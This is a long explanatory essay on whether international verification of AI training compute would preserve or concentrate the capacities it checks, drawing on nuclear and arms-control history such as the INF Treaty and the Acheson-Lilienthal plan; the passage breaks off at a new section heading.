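# Does verifying AI training compute entrench the capacities it monitors?

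## What compute verification is, and what entrenchment would mean

Developers train a large AI model by running a program that uses a very large body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs become useful. Compute verification is a set of proposed methods for checking how much computing power a party uses for training and what kind of model it trains. Most of the proposals are meant for international agreements, since a government that restricts its own developers wants evidence that a rival government is doing the same. They also raise an old question from nuclear inspection, which is whether checking a dangerous capacity helps to sustain it.

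### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a machine's speed. Training runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that suit the arithmetic of AI. A cluster links many accelerators so that they can work on one job, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. The same kind of chip can also run a finished model to produce outputs, which is called inference, so a cluster used for inference today could often train a new model next month.

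A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute above which some rule applies. As a realistic example, suppose one accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, after about 29 days. A thousand would need most of a year, and a single chip would need about eight centuries. In practice, then, such a threshold applies to organisations that control very large clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls AI development or deployment "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. It adds that the practical cut-off might be higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips.

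Data and algorithms matter to a model too, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives what has become the usual reason for counting compute, which is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large clusters need buildings, electricity and cooling that outsiders can notice. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. An inspector can count chips and estimate the operations they perform, but there is no agreed unit for the quality of a dataset or an idea. Baker and colleagues compare compute with the alternatives and conclude that accounting for it is less intrusive. Electricity has too many other uses for an inspector to account for all of it, and stored data and algorithms take up so little space that an inspector would have to look for them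 nearly everywhere.

Two parties who distrust each other can both count compute, but it is not a good measure of danger. Baker and colleagues concede that an inspector could be certain that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations and still not know whether the limit addressed the concern that prompted it. As algorithms improve, developers can also reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective.

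### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues propose a framework adapted from one used at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It starts with declarations, in which organisations that own or use large clusters would report what they own and what they run on it. The reports would cover model weights, training and usage data, and code. These are among the companies' most valuable secrets, so the inspected party would submit them through technology that lets an inspector run tests without taking the material away.

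Say a company declares that 20,000 accelerators spent three months training a medical model on a listed dataset. The inspector has four things to find out:

- **Accuracy.** Did this training run, on this data, really produce this model?
- **Properties.** If the declaration is true, does the model comply? A company can be perfectly honest about a training run that breaks the rules, for instance by declaring data that the agreement prohibits and hoping that nobody looks closely.
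- **Unaccounted use of known clusters.** Did the same accelerators do anything else in those three months? Here the inspector compares the declared jobs with the work that the machines could have done.
- **Hidden clusters.** Does the company, or the state behind it, control another large cluster that nobody declared, perhaps with its chips spread over many sites?

If the answers are all satisfactory, it follows that no large-scale violation has taken place, because every large-scale use is either declared or undeclared and the inspector has covered both. In practice, each answer is only probable. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would go wherever detection is least likely, so the regime is about as reliable as its weakest check. A moderate amount of unaccounted use in a known cluster could also combine with a moderate hidden cluster to make one large violation. To guard against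 this, Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin by setting the limit for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

Arguments about entrenchment often confuse verification with monitoring, licensing and enforcement. Monitoring is gathering evidence, such as a satellite picture of a new data centre or a log of power use. Verification also includes judging whether the evidence fits the agreed rule. Licensing is giving permission in advance. A state could license training runs without ever checking whether anyone kept to the terms, or verify a flat ban without issuing any licences. Enforcement is what happens to a violator after the finding. In the nuclear case, the IAEA judges compliance but leaves enforcement to states, referring apparent violations to them mainly through the UN Security Council.

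Checking and enforcing are harder to separate with AI hardware. A chip that refuses to run unapproved work both verifies compliance and enforces it, and a map of everybody's clusters could help a government that later wanted to cut them off or attack them. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution with dual-purpose mechanisms, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The distinction matters for entrenchment because, if a scheme leaves three licensed companies in control of a market, the fault may lie in the licensing, and an objection to the licensing would not automatically count against inspection.

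### Existing rules and the diplomatic position

The best-known threshold now in law is in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in a class with extra duties. The developer calculates the figure that triggers these duties and notifies the European Commission, which may request documents and conduct its own evaluations.

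American rules have taken a similar shape. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and, separately, on very large clusters, which would have covered both use and ownership. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, also uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim about risks and safeguards. That goes further than pure self-reporting, although the claims concern safety practices more than operation counts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the EU, the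 United States and China all have self-reporting requirements, and that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification. In the terms of the framework above, these governments have begun to collect declarations, but few mechanisms exist for testing them.

No international regime for verifying training compute is in force, and the technical means are unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the devices proposed for chips and data centres until much more research is done, though whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could give some assurance sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. This conclusion is more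 optimistic, but the two judgements are compatible because both make the outcome depend on work that nobody has yet completed.

Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI picked up in the autumn of 2026, but it dealt with matters other than compute verification. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*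 (2026) quotes nearly matching passages from the two sides, which describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither passage provides for inspecting data centres or counting compute.

Even the incident channel would take preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in the same article that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

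The United States and China reached no verification agreement in November. Bessent said at the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. On 20 November, after returning from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, gives no mechanism for checking that promise, and it is hard to see how monitoring training compute could do so. The dispatch also doesn't describe a formal session of the dialogue. Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its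 restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, which organises exchanges between Chinese and Western scientists, published a twelve-author paper on what the two countries could check about each other. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete, testable claims, and they sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They present the work as preparation for more capable systems that may call for more ambitious measures. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take further research, testing and contact with public authorities. Negotiators could one day use this research agenda, but no compute verification regime exists yet. Any claim that such a regime entrenches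 something is therefore a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from proposals and from older kinds of inspection.

### Three claims inside one charge

Entrenchment here means that a verification regime leaves a capacity larger, more durable or more concentrated than it would be under a stated alternative. The charge that compute verification does this is a reconstruction that combines three separate claims from different literatures. A writer who makes one of these claims may well reject the others.

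*Presupposition* is the claim that the inspector must possess the capacity under inspection. To check that a declared training run gave the declared result, an inspector may want to rerun part of it, which requires accelerators and people who understand frontier training. Baker and colleagues expect one of their approaches to require separate trusted clusters, meaning computers that both sides accept as secure for analysing evidence. But "the capacity" could mean anything from a few racks of chips to a laboratory able to rival the ones it inspects, and the claim is alarming only near the upper end. Presupposition is also not enough for entrenchment, because if the inspector is a government that would have owned the chips anyway, inspection has not added to the world's stock of them.

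*Preservation* is the claim that permitted and inspected use keeps the capacity in existence. This is close to an explicit aim of a prominent proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and halt dangerous advances, while leaving current, safe applications available. People could go on using today's models, so many of the accelerators, engineers and power contracts would presumably stay in place. A party that later decided to break the agreement could use them, so its breakout time, the time between deciding on the prohibited act and completing it, would be shorter than if it had to build clusters from nothing. The claim is weakest on causation, because customers pay for inference with or without inspectors. Anyone who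 blames verification has to show that it, rather than ordinary demand, keeps the machines running.

*Concentration* is the claim that the regime hands power to a few. The few might be the states that write the rules, the companies that can afford to comply, or the inspectors, who would learn a great deal about everyone. Supporters of verification also recognise this risk. Baker and colleagues list the centralising of information and power among the harms that verification could do. They also mention using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states, as one way of bringing every relevant state into an agreement, which looks much like what critics fear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues endorse only policies that they believe avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Their example of misuse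 is concentrating power in a small set of companies, and the policies they endorse include faster development of verification technology. So they see concentration as a risk that good design can avoid, and a critic who thinks it is unavoidable needs to explain why design will fail.

One claim can be true without the other. An agreement that relied on satellites and interviews would give its inspectors little need to own a cluster, but it could still leave a large inspected industry in place.

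### Larger, more durable or more concentrated than what?

Each claim needs a comparison before anyone can say whether it is true, and three comparisons come up repeatedly.

With *no agreement*, states and companies build as fast as money, chips and electricity allow. This is the present situation, apart from domestic rules and export controls.

A *shutdown of large clusters* would mean switching them off or dismantling them, including those that do harmless work. It would also need checking, but under the framework of Baker and colleagues, most of the checking would be unnecessary. With no large-scale uses to declare, inspectors would mainly look for hidden clusters and make sure that idle ones stayed idle.

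The third comparison is *export controls without verification of use*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes checks on where exported chips end up, who acquires or rents them, and what users do with them. Controls can operate with only the first two checks, in which case nobody examines what the chips are used for. The American measures of November 2026 are mostly of this type. According to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story published by Mint, the new interim rule increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers.

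Suppose a state has one million accelerators in large clusters today. The invented figures below give its position five years from now under four policies, to show how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Policy | Accelerators in large clusters | Operators of large clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with verified use | 1.2 million | 3 |
| No agreement | 4 million | 6 |
| Shutdown of large clusters | 0 | 0 |
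| Export controls, use unverified | 0.8 million | 5 |

Compared with no agreement, the verified agreement has cut the state's capacity by 70 per cent, so the preservation claim looks wrong. The concentration claim looks right, because the number of operators has halved. Compared with a shutdown, the agreement has preserved all 1.2 million accelerators. Compared with export controls, it has left the state with 50 per cent more capacity, held by fewer operators.

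The export-control row is more plausible than it may seem. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how exported chips are used, instead of banning exports to whole countries, could earn American suppliers more revenue and still meet the bans' security objectives. The extra revenue would mostly come from selling more chips, some of them to countries that now go without. Export controls could also expand capacity, but outside the reach of verification. Bessent attributed China's small orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could then buy under licence, to its effort to build its own chip industry. If controls speed up that effort, they may eventually leave China with a larger capacity that foreign inspectors can't see.

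Which row deserves the most weight depends partly on which policies governments could really adopt. *Recent work on AI workload verification* is a survey on the forum LessWrong by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert. He argues that because the tools are not ready, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification would let the data centres turn back on. Someone who thinks a shutdown is attainable can read that as an admission that verification causes entrenchment. David instead concludes that tools closer to readiness make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely, so the alternative he has in mind is no treaty.

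## Dual-use technology and the cost of inspecting it

Whether a verified agreement is realistic depends partly on what governments would give up by accepting inspection. The money spent on inspectors is a small part of this. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons because access that reveals cheating also reveals weaknesses that an adversary can exploit in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. Honest states face it too, since inspectors could still find a badly guarded base or an empty ammunition store.

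### The trade-off between detection and exposure

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other tries to catch it. In each period the first state can invest in arms at a cost k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a deal deters cheating when

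(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose, and G is what the cheat would gain from having the new weapons, compared with facing punishment. The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because a monitor notices the attempt.

In an invented example where S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and the investment has a 10 per cent chance of success, the monitor must detect at least one in three failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the monitor must detect at least seven in eight. So a state that can arm quickly needs much closer watching. The same presumably holds for a state that already runs large AI clusters and could switch them to a prohibited training run at short notice.

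Satellites and spies can sometimes detect cheating often enough to deter it on their own. Otherwise the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. Deterring cheating requires a minimum level of access, but above some maximum the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If access reveals only whether the monitored state is complying, there is no maximum, and in the model the two states can always make some deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Much of the hope for privacy-preserving verification depends on getting close to that condition.

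Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly inspections can go when the trade-off is severe. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of overthrow. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting his domestic opponents. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

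Negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went better. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Both sides understood that some violations might go undetected, but they judged detection good enough and the loss of secrecy tolerable.

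Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have avoided such problems by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been far easier to monitor because inspectors would not have had to distinguish tractors from tanks, but the powers would have lost the vehicles' civilian value. Their model doesn't cover such deals. The equivalent today would be shutting down every large AI cluster. On this reasoning, intrusive inspection and a surviving civilian industry tend to occur together because states want to keep the civilian benefits, so the pairing does not show that inspection keeps the industry alive.

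### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every weapon has a civilian relative, so dual use alone can't explain why states limited battleships but not drones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It has four attributes:

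- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, whereas the biological agents in a weapons laboratory may be the same microscopic ones that a vaccine laboratory handles.
- **Development pathway.** Military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and processes, or they may diverge early, which makes it costly to switch.
- **Doctrine and deployment.** Armed forces may put the technology in recognisable places or use it in recognisable ways.
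- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the longer other states have to notice.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of its uses, and marginal cost, since cheaper units spread further. Integration matters because an inspector looking for one banned model in a drone factory may also learn about many other drones, some of them military, and about their batteries and suppliers. A nuclear plant is usually separate from the rest of a country's forces, so an inspector there learns less about them.

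A deal needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection does more damage when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe derive four hypotheses from the combinations of these two variables.

| | Niche technology | Ubiquitous technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few problems of detection or disclosure. 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Modest prospects. States use their own intelligence or restrict inspections to protect secrets. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
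| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 cases, including nuclear technology | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones |

To test its hypotheses, the study lists every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. It checks the list against the text of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and uses histories of negotiations to find failed attempts at agreement. The result is 24 technologies but 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time.

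The five dead-zone cases, which also include motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970, produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons show both difficulties. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from inspection could pose "an unacceptable risk".

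The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, which Vaynman and Volpe coded themselves. They don't claim that technology decides the outcome, and they set aside the balance of power and domestic politics to isolate technology's effect.

At the end of their article, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones and differ only in their code, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Governments would refuse that access because AI is spreading through their armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their conclusion is about AI as software with military applications, however, and a training cluster is a large physical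 installation.

### What the rocket case suggests for AI facilities

A technology can leave the dead zone or the areas next to it, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch facilities, but they couldn't show what the rockets were for. A 1962 American intelligence estimate had reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space facilities on site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

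By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger, still used liquid fuel and lifted off from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites for the same change, and note that negotiators also changed the unit they counted. SALT limited silos and submarines because satellites could see them more reliably than the missiles inside. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the intelligence estimate of 1971 pointed to physical differences between the rockets, which had little to do with the satellites. Politics also mattered, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons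 than the United States. One case can't separate these influences, but it suggests that governments could make AI facilities look different, improve the sensors, or limit something that existing sensors can count. A compute threshold is an attempt at the last of these.

An agreement might make the facilities look different by requiring separate buildings for training and inference. Large training runs generally need thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly, whereas a single copy of a finished model usually runs on far fewer. The agreement could therefore require inference sites to have only slow links between small groups of chips. Inspectors would check the cabling there and closely monitor only the small number of training sites. If military and intelligence work moved out of those training sites, the design would also reduce integration, and inspectors would come across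 fewer secrets.

This is an extrapolation from the rocket case, and there are reasons to doubt it. Rockets diverged because sending heavy loads into space and surviving a nuclear attack are different jobs. Owners of accelerators, by contrast, benefit from moving the same chips between training and inference as demand changes. A state could also rewire a data centre much faster than it could dig missile silos. The distinction between training and inference is itself becoming less useful. Developers already run inference inside training, when a model attempts tasks and learns from its own outputs, and a reasoning model can gain abilities by computing for longer after training has finished. Separation would at best help inspectors find large training runs, not determine whether the finished model was for a hospital or an army.

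### Where AI compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe did not apply their theory to compute. They exclude components such as microprocessors from their cases, along with general means of production. In their appendix, they quickly coded some excluded technologies and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they warn that counting such technologies as dead-zone failures would exaggerate the effect of dual use, because states had little to gain from limiting them. Their treatment of nuclear technology favours extending the theory to compute, since they coded the capacity to produce bomb material, and a large cluster might play a similar part in producing a dangerous model.

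The codes also depend on what the agreement forbids. The table below gives a reconstructed coding for two boundaries. In the first four rows, "high" means that an inspector could easily tell the two sides of the boundary apart. In the last two rows, it means high integration.

| Attribute | Civilian against military use | Permitted against prohibited training |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Low. The same chips, buildings and power supplies serve both | High if the rule limits size, because a very large run needs a large site. Low if it limits data or purpose |
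| Development pathway | Low. Both can begin with the same general model | Mixed. The steps are the same, but a larger run needs more chips or more time |
| Doctrine and deployment | Low to mixed. Some military clusters are on closed sites, others share commercial data centres | Mixed. Operators can declare training sites, but they can also spread a run over several |
| Speed of conversion | Low. New software may be enough | Mixed. A prohibited run can start quickly, but it may take weeks or months to finish |
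| Pervasiveness | High. AI has uses throughout the economy and the armed forces | High, unless a site does nothing except training |
| Marginal cost | Mixed. Frontier clusters are very expensive, but each operation gets cheaper | Mixed, for the same reason |

Compute is in the dead zone for an agreement that bans military AI but allows civilian AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, applies both theories and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

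A limit on the size of training runs does better, because it moves compute some way towards the cell with warships and aircraft, where states have agreed limits by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting where inspectors could go. But a rule about the data or purpose of a run would put compute back in the dead zone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones, so it recommends technology that monitors computations in real time and, ideally, blocks violations.

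Inspectors faced the problem of general-purpose machines after the First World War, when the Allies had to decide which machines in some 7,000 German factories were specially intended for making weapons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this was difficult, and the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. Coe and Vaynman are more positive, citing British and French officials who thought the supervision had worked. Even if those officials were right, Germany had lost the war and had little power to refuse inspection. The British government wouldn't accept permanent inspection at home, partly because it would have shown France how few military supplies Britain had.

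*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers a more hopeful hypothesis, that the amount of compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If research confirmed this, a compute limit would be a better proxy for military danger than it now appears, but inspectors would still need a way to tell which training runs were military.

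*The Manhattan Trap* treats the development of superintelligence as a special case, in which an agreement could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security. Under Coe and Vaynman's model, this could be true if governments expected little benefit from winning the race, because G would be small and a modest detection rate would deter them. But for a government that expected a lasting military lead, G would be very large, and inspectors would need to watch it much more closely.

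### Why more monitoring can lead to demands for still more

The trade-off may also get worse during negotiations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold and let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement would give each side warning without requiring either to stop, which he considers weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful. He thinks it most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last. Even in this case, he argues, restricted access, demands for certainty and fears of espionage would reinforce one another.

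Suppose an American company sends the joint body daily totals of its chip use. Chinese analysts combine these with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to estimate when the next model is due. The company then offers monthly totals instead, which make an undeclared run easier to hide, so critics in both capitals demand visits to the data centres. But visits would reveal more than the daily totals did, so the company and its government resist them even more. Better AI makes this worse, because software that finds a hidden run in the records can also find commercial and military secrets in them. A rival can also store today's records and analyse them with next year's models.

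Engineers also can't end the argument by declaring detection good enough, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. The instruments of the time couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and seismology alone couldn't settle them.

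Opponents of the ban could also point out that exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity muffles its signal. They assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, where the disputed inspections would have been necessary. Negotiators of a compute agreement would face similar disputes over what size of undeclared training run they must be able to detect, and how soon.

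One reply to Daley is that technology can separate the compliance signal from the secret. The INF exit sensor did this mechanically, and cryptographic methods might do it for computation. Daley accepts part of this reply and turns it into a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring channel should keep the answer about compliance separate from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites recent work that measures and reduces leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. But even if the channel reveals only the compliance answer, a rival can still combine that answer with satellite images, and nobody has shown that filtering would work against a determined state across a whole verification regime.

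How much filtering would help, if it worked, depends on why negotiations fail. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition largely as a symptom of what inspection exposes. In their account, if inspection exposed nothing, each side could accept whatever level of monitoring the other side's hawks demanded, and disputes over whether monitoring was adequate would matter much less. They list Gallagher among scholars who see domestic politics as the more important obstacle. On that view, filtering would remove an honest objection to inspection, but opponents could still raise others for tactical reasons.

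The Cold War record gives each view some support. According to the appendix by Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe for the United States, expecting Moscow to refuse and leave them the moral high ground. This fits Gallagher's account. In the INF talks, however, the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories led Washington to ask for less, which is evidence that the feedback loop isn't inevitable. Reciprocity could have the same effect on compute verification, provided that each side has secrets it values about equally. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises her 2026 book as showing that domestic uncertainty, from leadership changes or social unrest, can also enable arms control.

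When governments do reach an agreement, they often leave out the most sensitive sites. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground testing to continue. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran put reactors and centrifuge plants under close monitoring but did not cover the military bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place. A compute agreement with the same compromise might monitor commercial data centres closely and exempt military and intelligence clusters. Compared with no agreement, that exemption could concentrate a larger share of the remaining frontier capacity in armed forces and intelligence agencies.

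### Who has inspected whom

Past treaties also differ in who does the inspecting. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguish inspectors sent by the parties, inspectors from an organisation the treaty creates, and inspectors borrowed from an existing organisation. The work came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, so it is best to treat it as a quick description of a useful data set.

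In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. If the percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, that is 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. Daley's joint technical body for the United States and China would be unusual, since bilateral treaties have so rarely used institutional inspectors.

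Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. Bilateral treaties instead protected each side's own satellites and listening posts, and they contain all 10 clauses that forbid interference with such systems and all 7 that forbid concealment from them. The data cover only treaties that states concluded, so they can't show which arrangements would have prevented the failures that Vaynman and Volpe studied.

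Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They acknowledge that the nuclear and chemical precedents fit AI imperfectly. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than detecting a substance, and they would have to keep revising their procedures because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Accusations from a neutral body would look less partisan, and Coe and Vaynman agree that in principle a third party could avoid the transparency-security trade-off by reporting only whether each side complied. But both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to trust inspectors with its own.

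The proposal also includes automatic inspections, triggered by unusual patterns of computing, so that no state has to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron. The treaty's drafters would still have to decide how unusual a pattern must be to trigger an inspection, and they would probably argue about that threshold much as Washington and Moscow argued about whether to allow three inspections or seven.

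## Nuclear inspection and the industry it permits

In 1946, American officials were weighing whether to inspect a dangerous industry or remove it from national control. That January, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They first looked for a workable inspection system, but within two months they agreed unanimously that inspection would fail as the main safeguard as long as nations ran their own atomic plants.

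### The 1946 plan for international ownership

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, pointed out that the routes to atomic power and to a bomb are the same for much of the way. If a treaty allowed one and banned the other, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. The report cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone good enough for the job would want it.

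The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. This is an early version of the presupposition claim. The consultants concluded that the controlling agency should do its own research and run its own plants, not that control should be abandoned.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's useful supplies of uranium and thorium. Only the Authority could mine uranium, enrich it, run reactors that made plutonium, or study atomic explosives. Nations could keep activities the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine. Inspectors would no longer need to judge intentions, because a government that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever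 it planned to do with the ore.

The plan would have deliberately concentrated the dangerous capacity, and probably enlarged it. The consultants expected about one kilowatt from dangerous reactors for every kilowatt from safe ones, because safe power reactors would run on fuel that only dangerous plants could make. They also accepted, in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that any plan for international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. Acheson's committee estimated that the information other governments would need just to debate the plan might save a capable nation up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

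The consultants were too optimistic in thinking that the Authority could "denature" plutonium so that nations could use it in power reactors but not easily in bombs. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that even ordinary power reactors produce plutonium usable in weapons. The consultants did warn that the line between safe and dangerous activities would not stay fixed. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations later in 1946, so nobody found out whether an international owner would have been easier to trust than a national one.

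### Safeguards in exchange for technology

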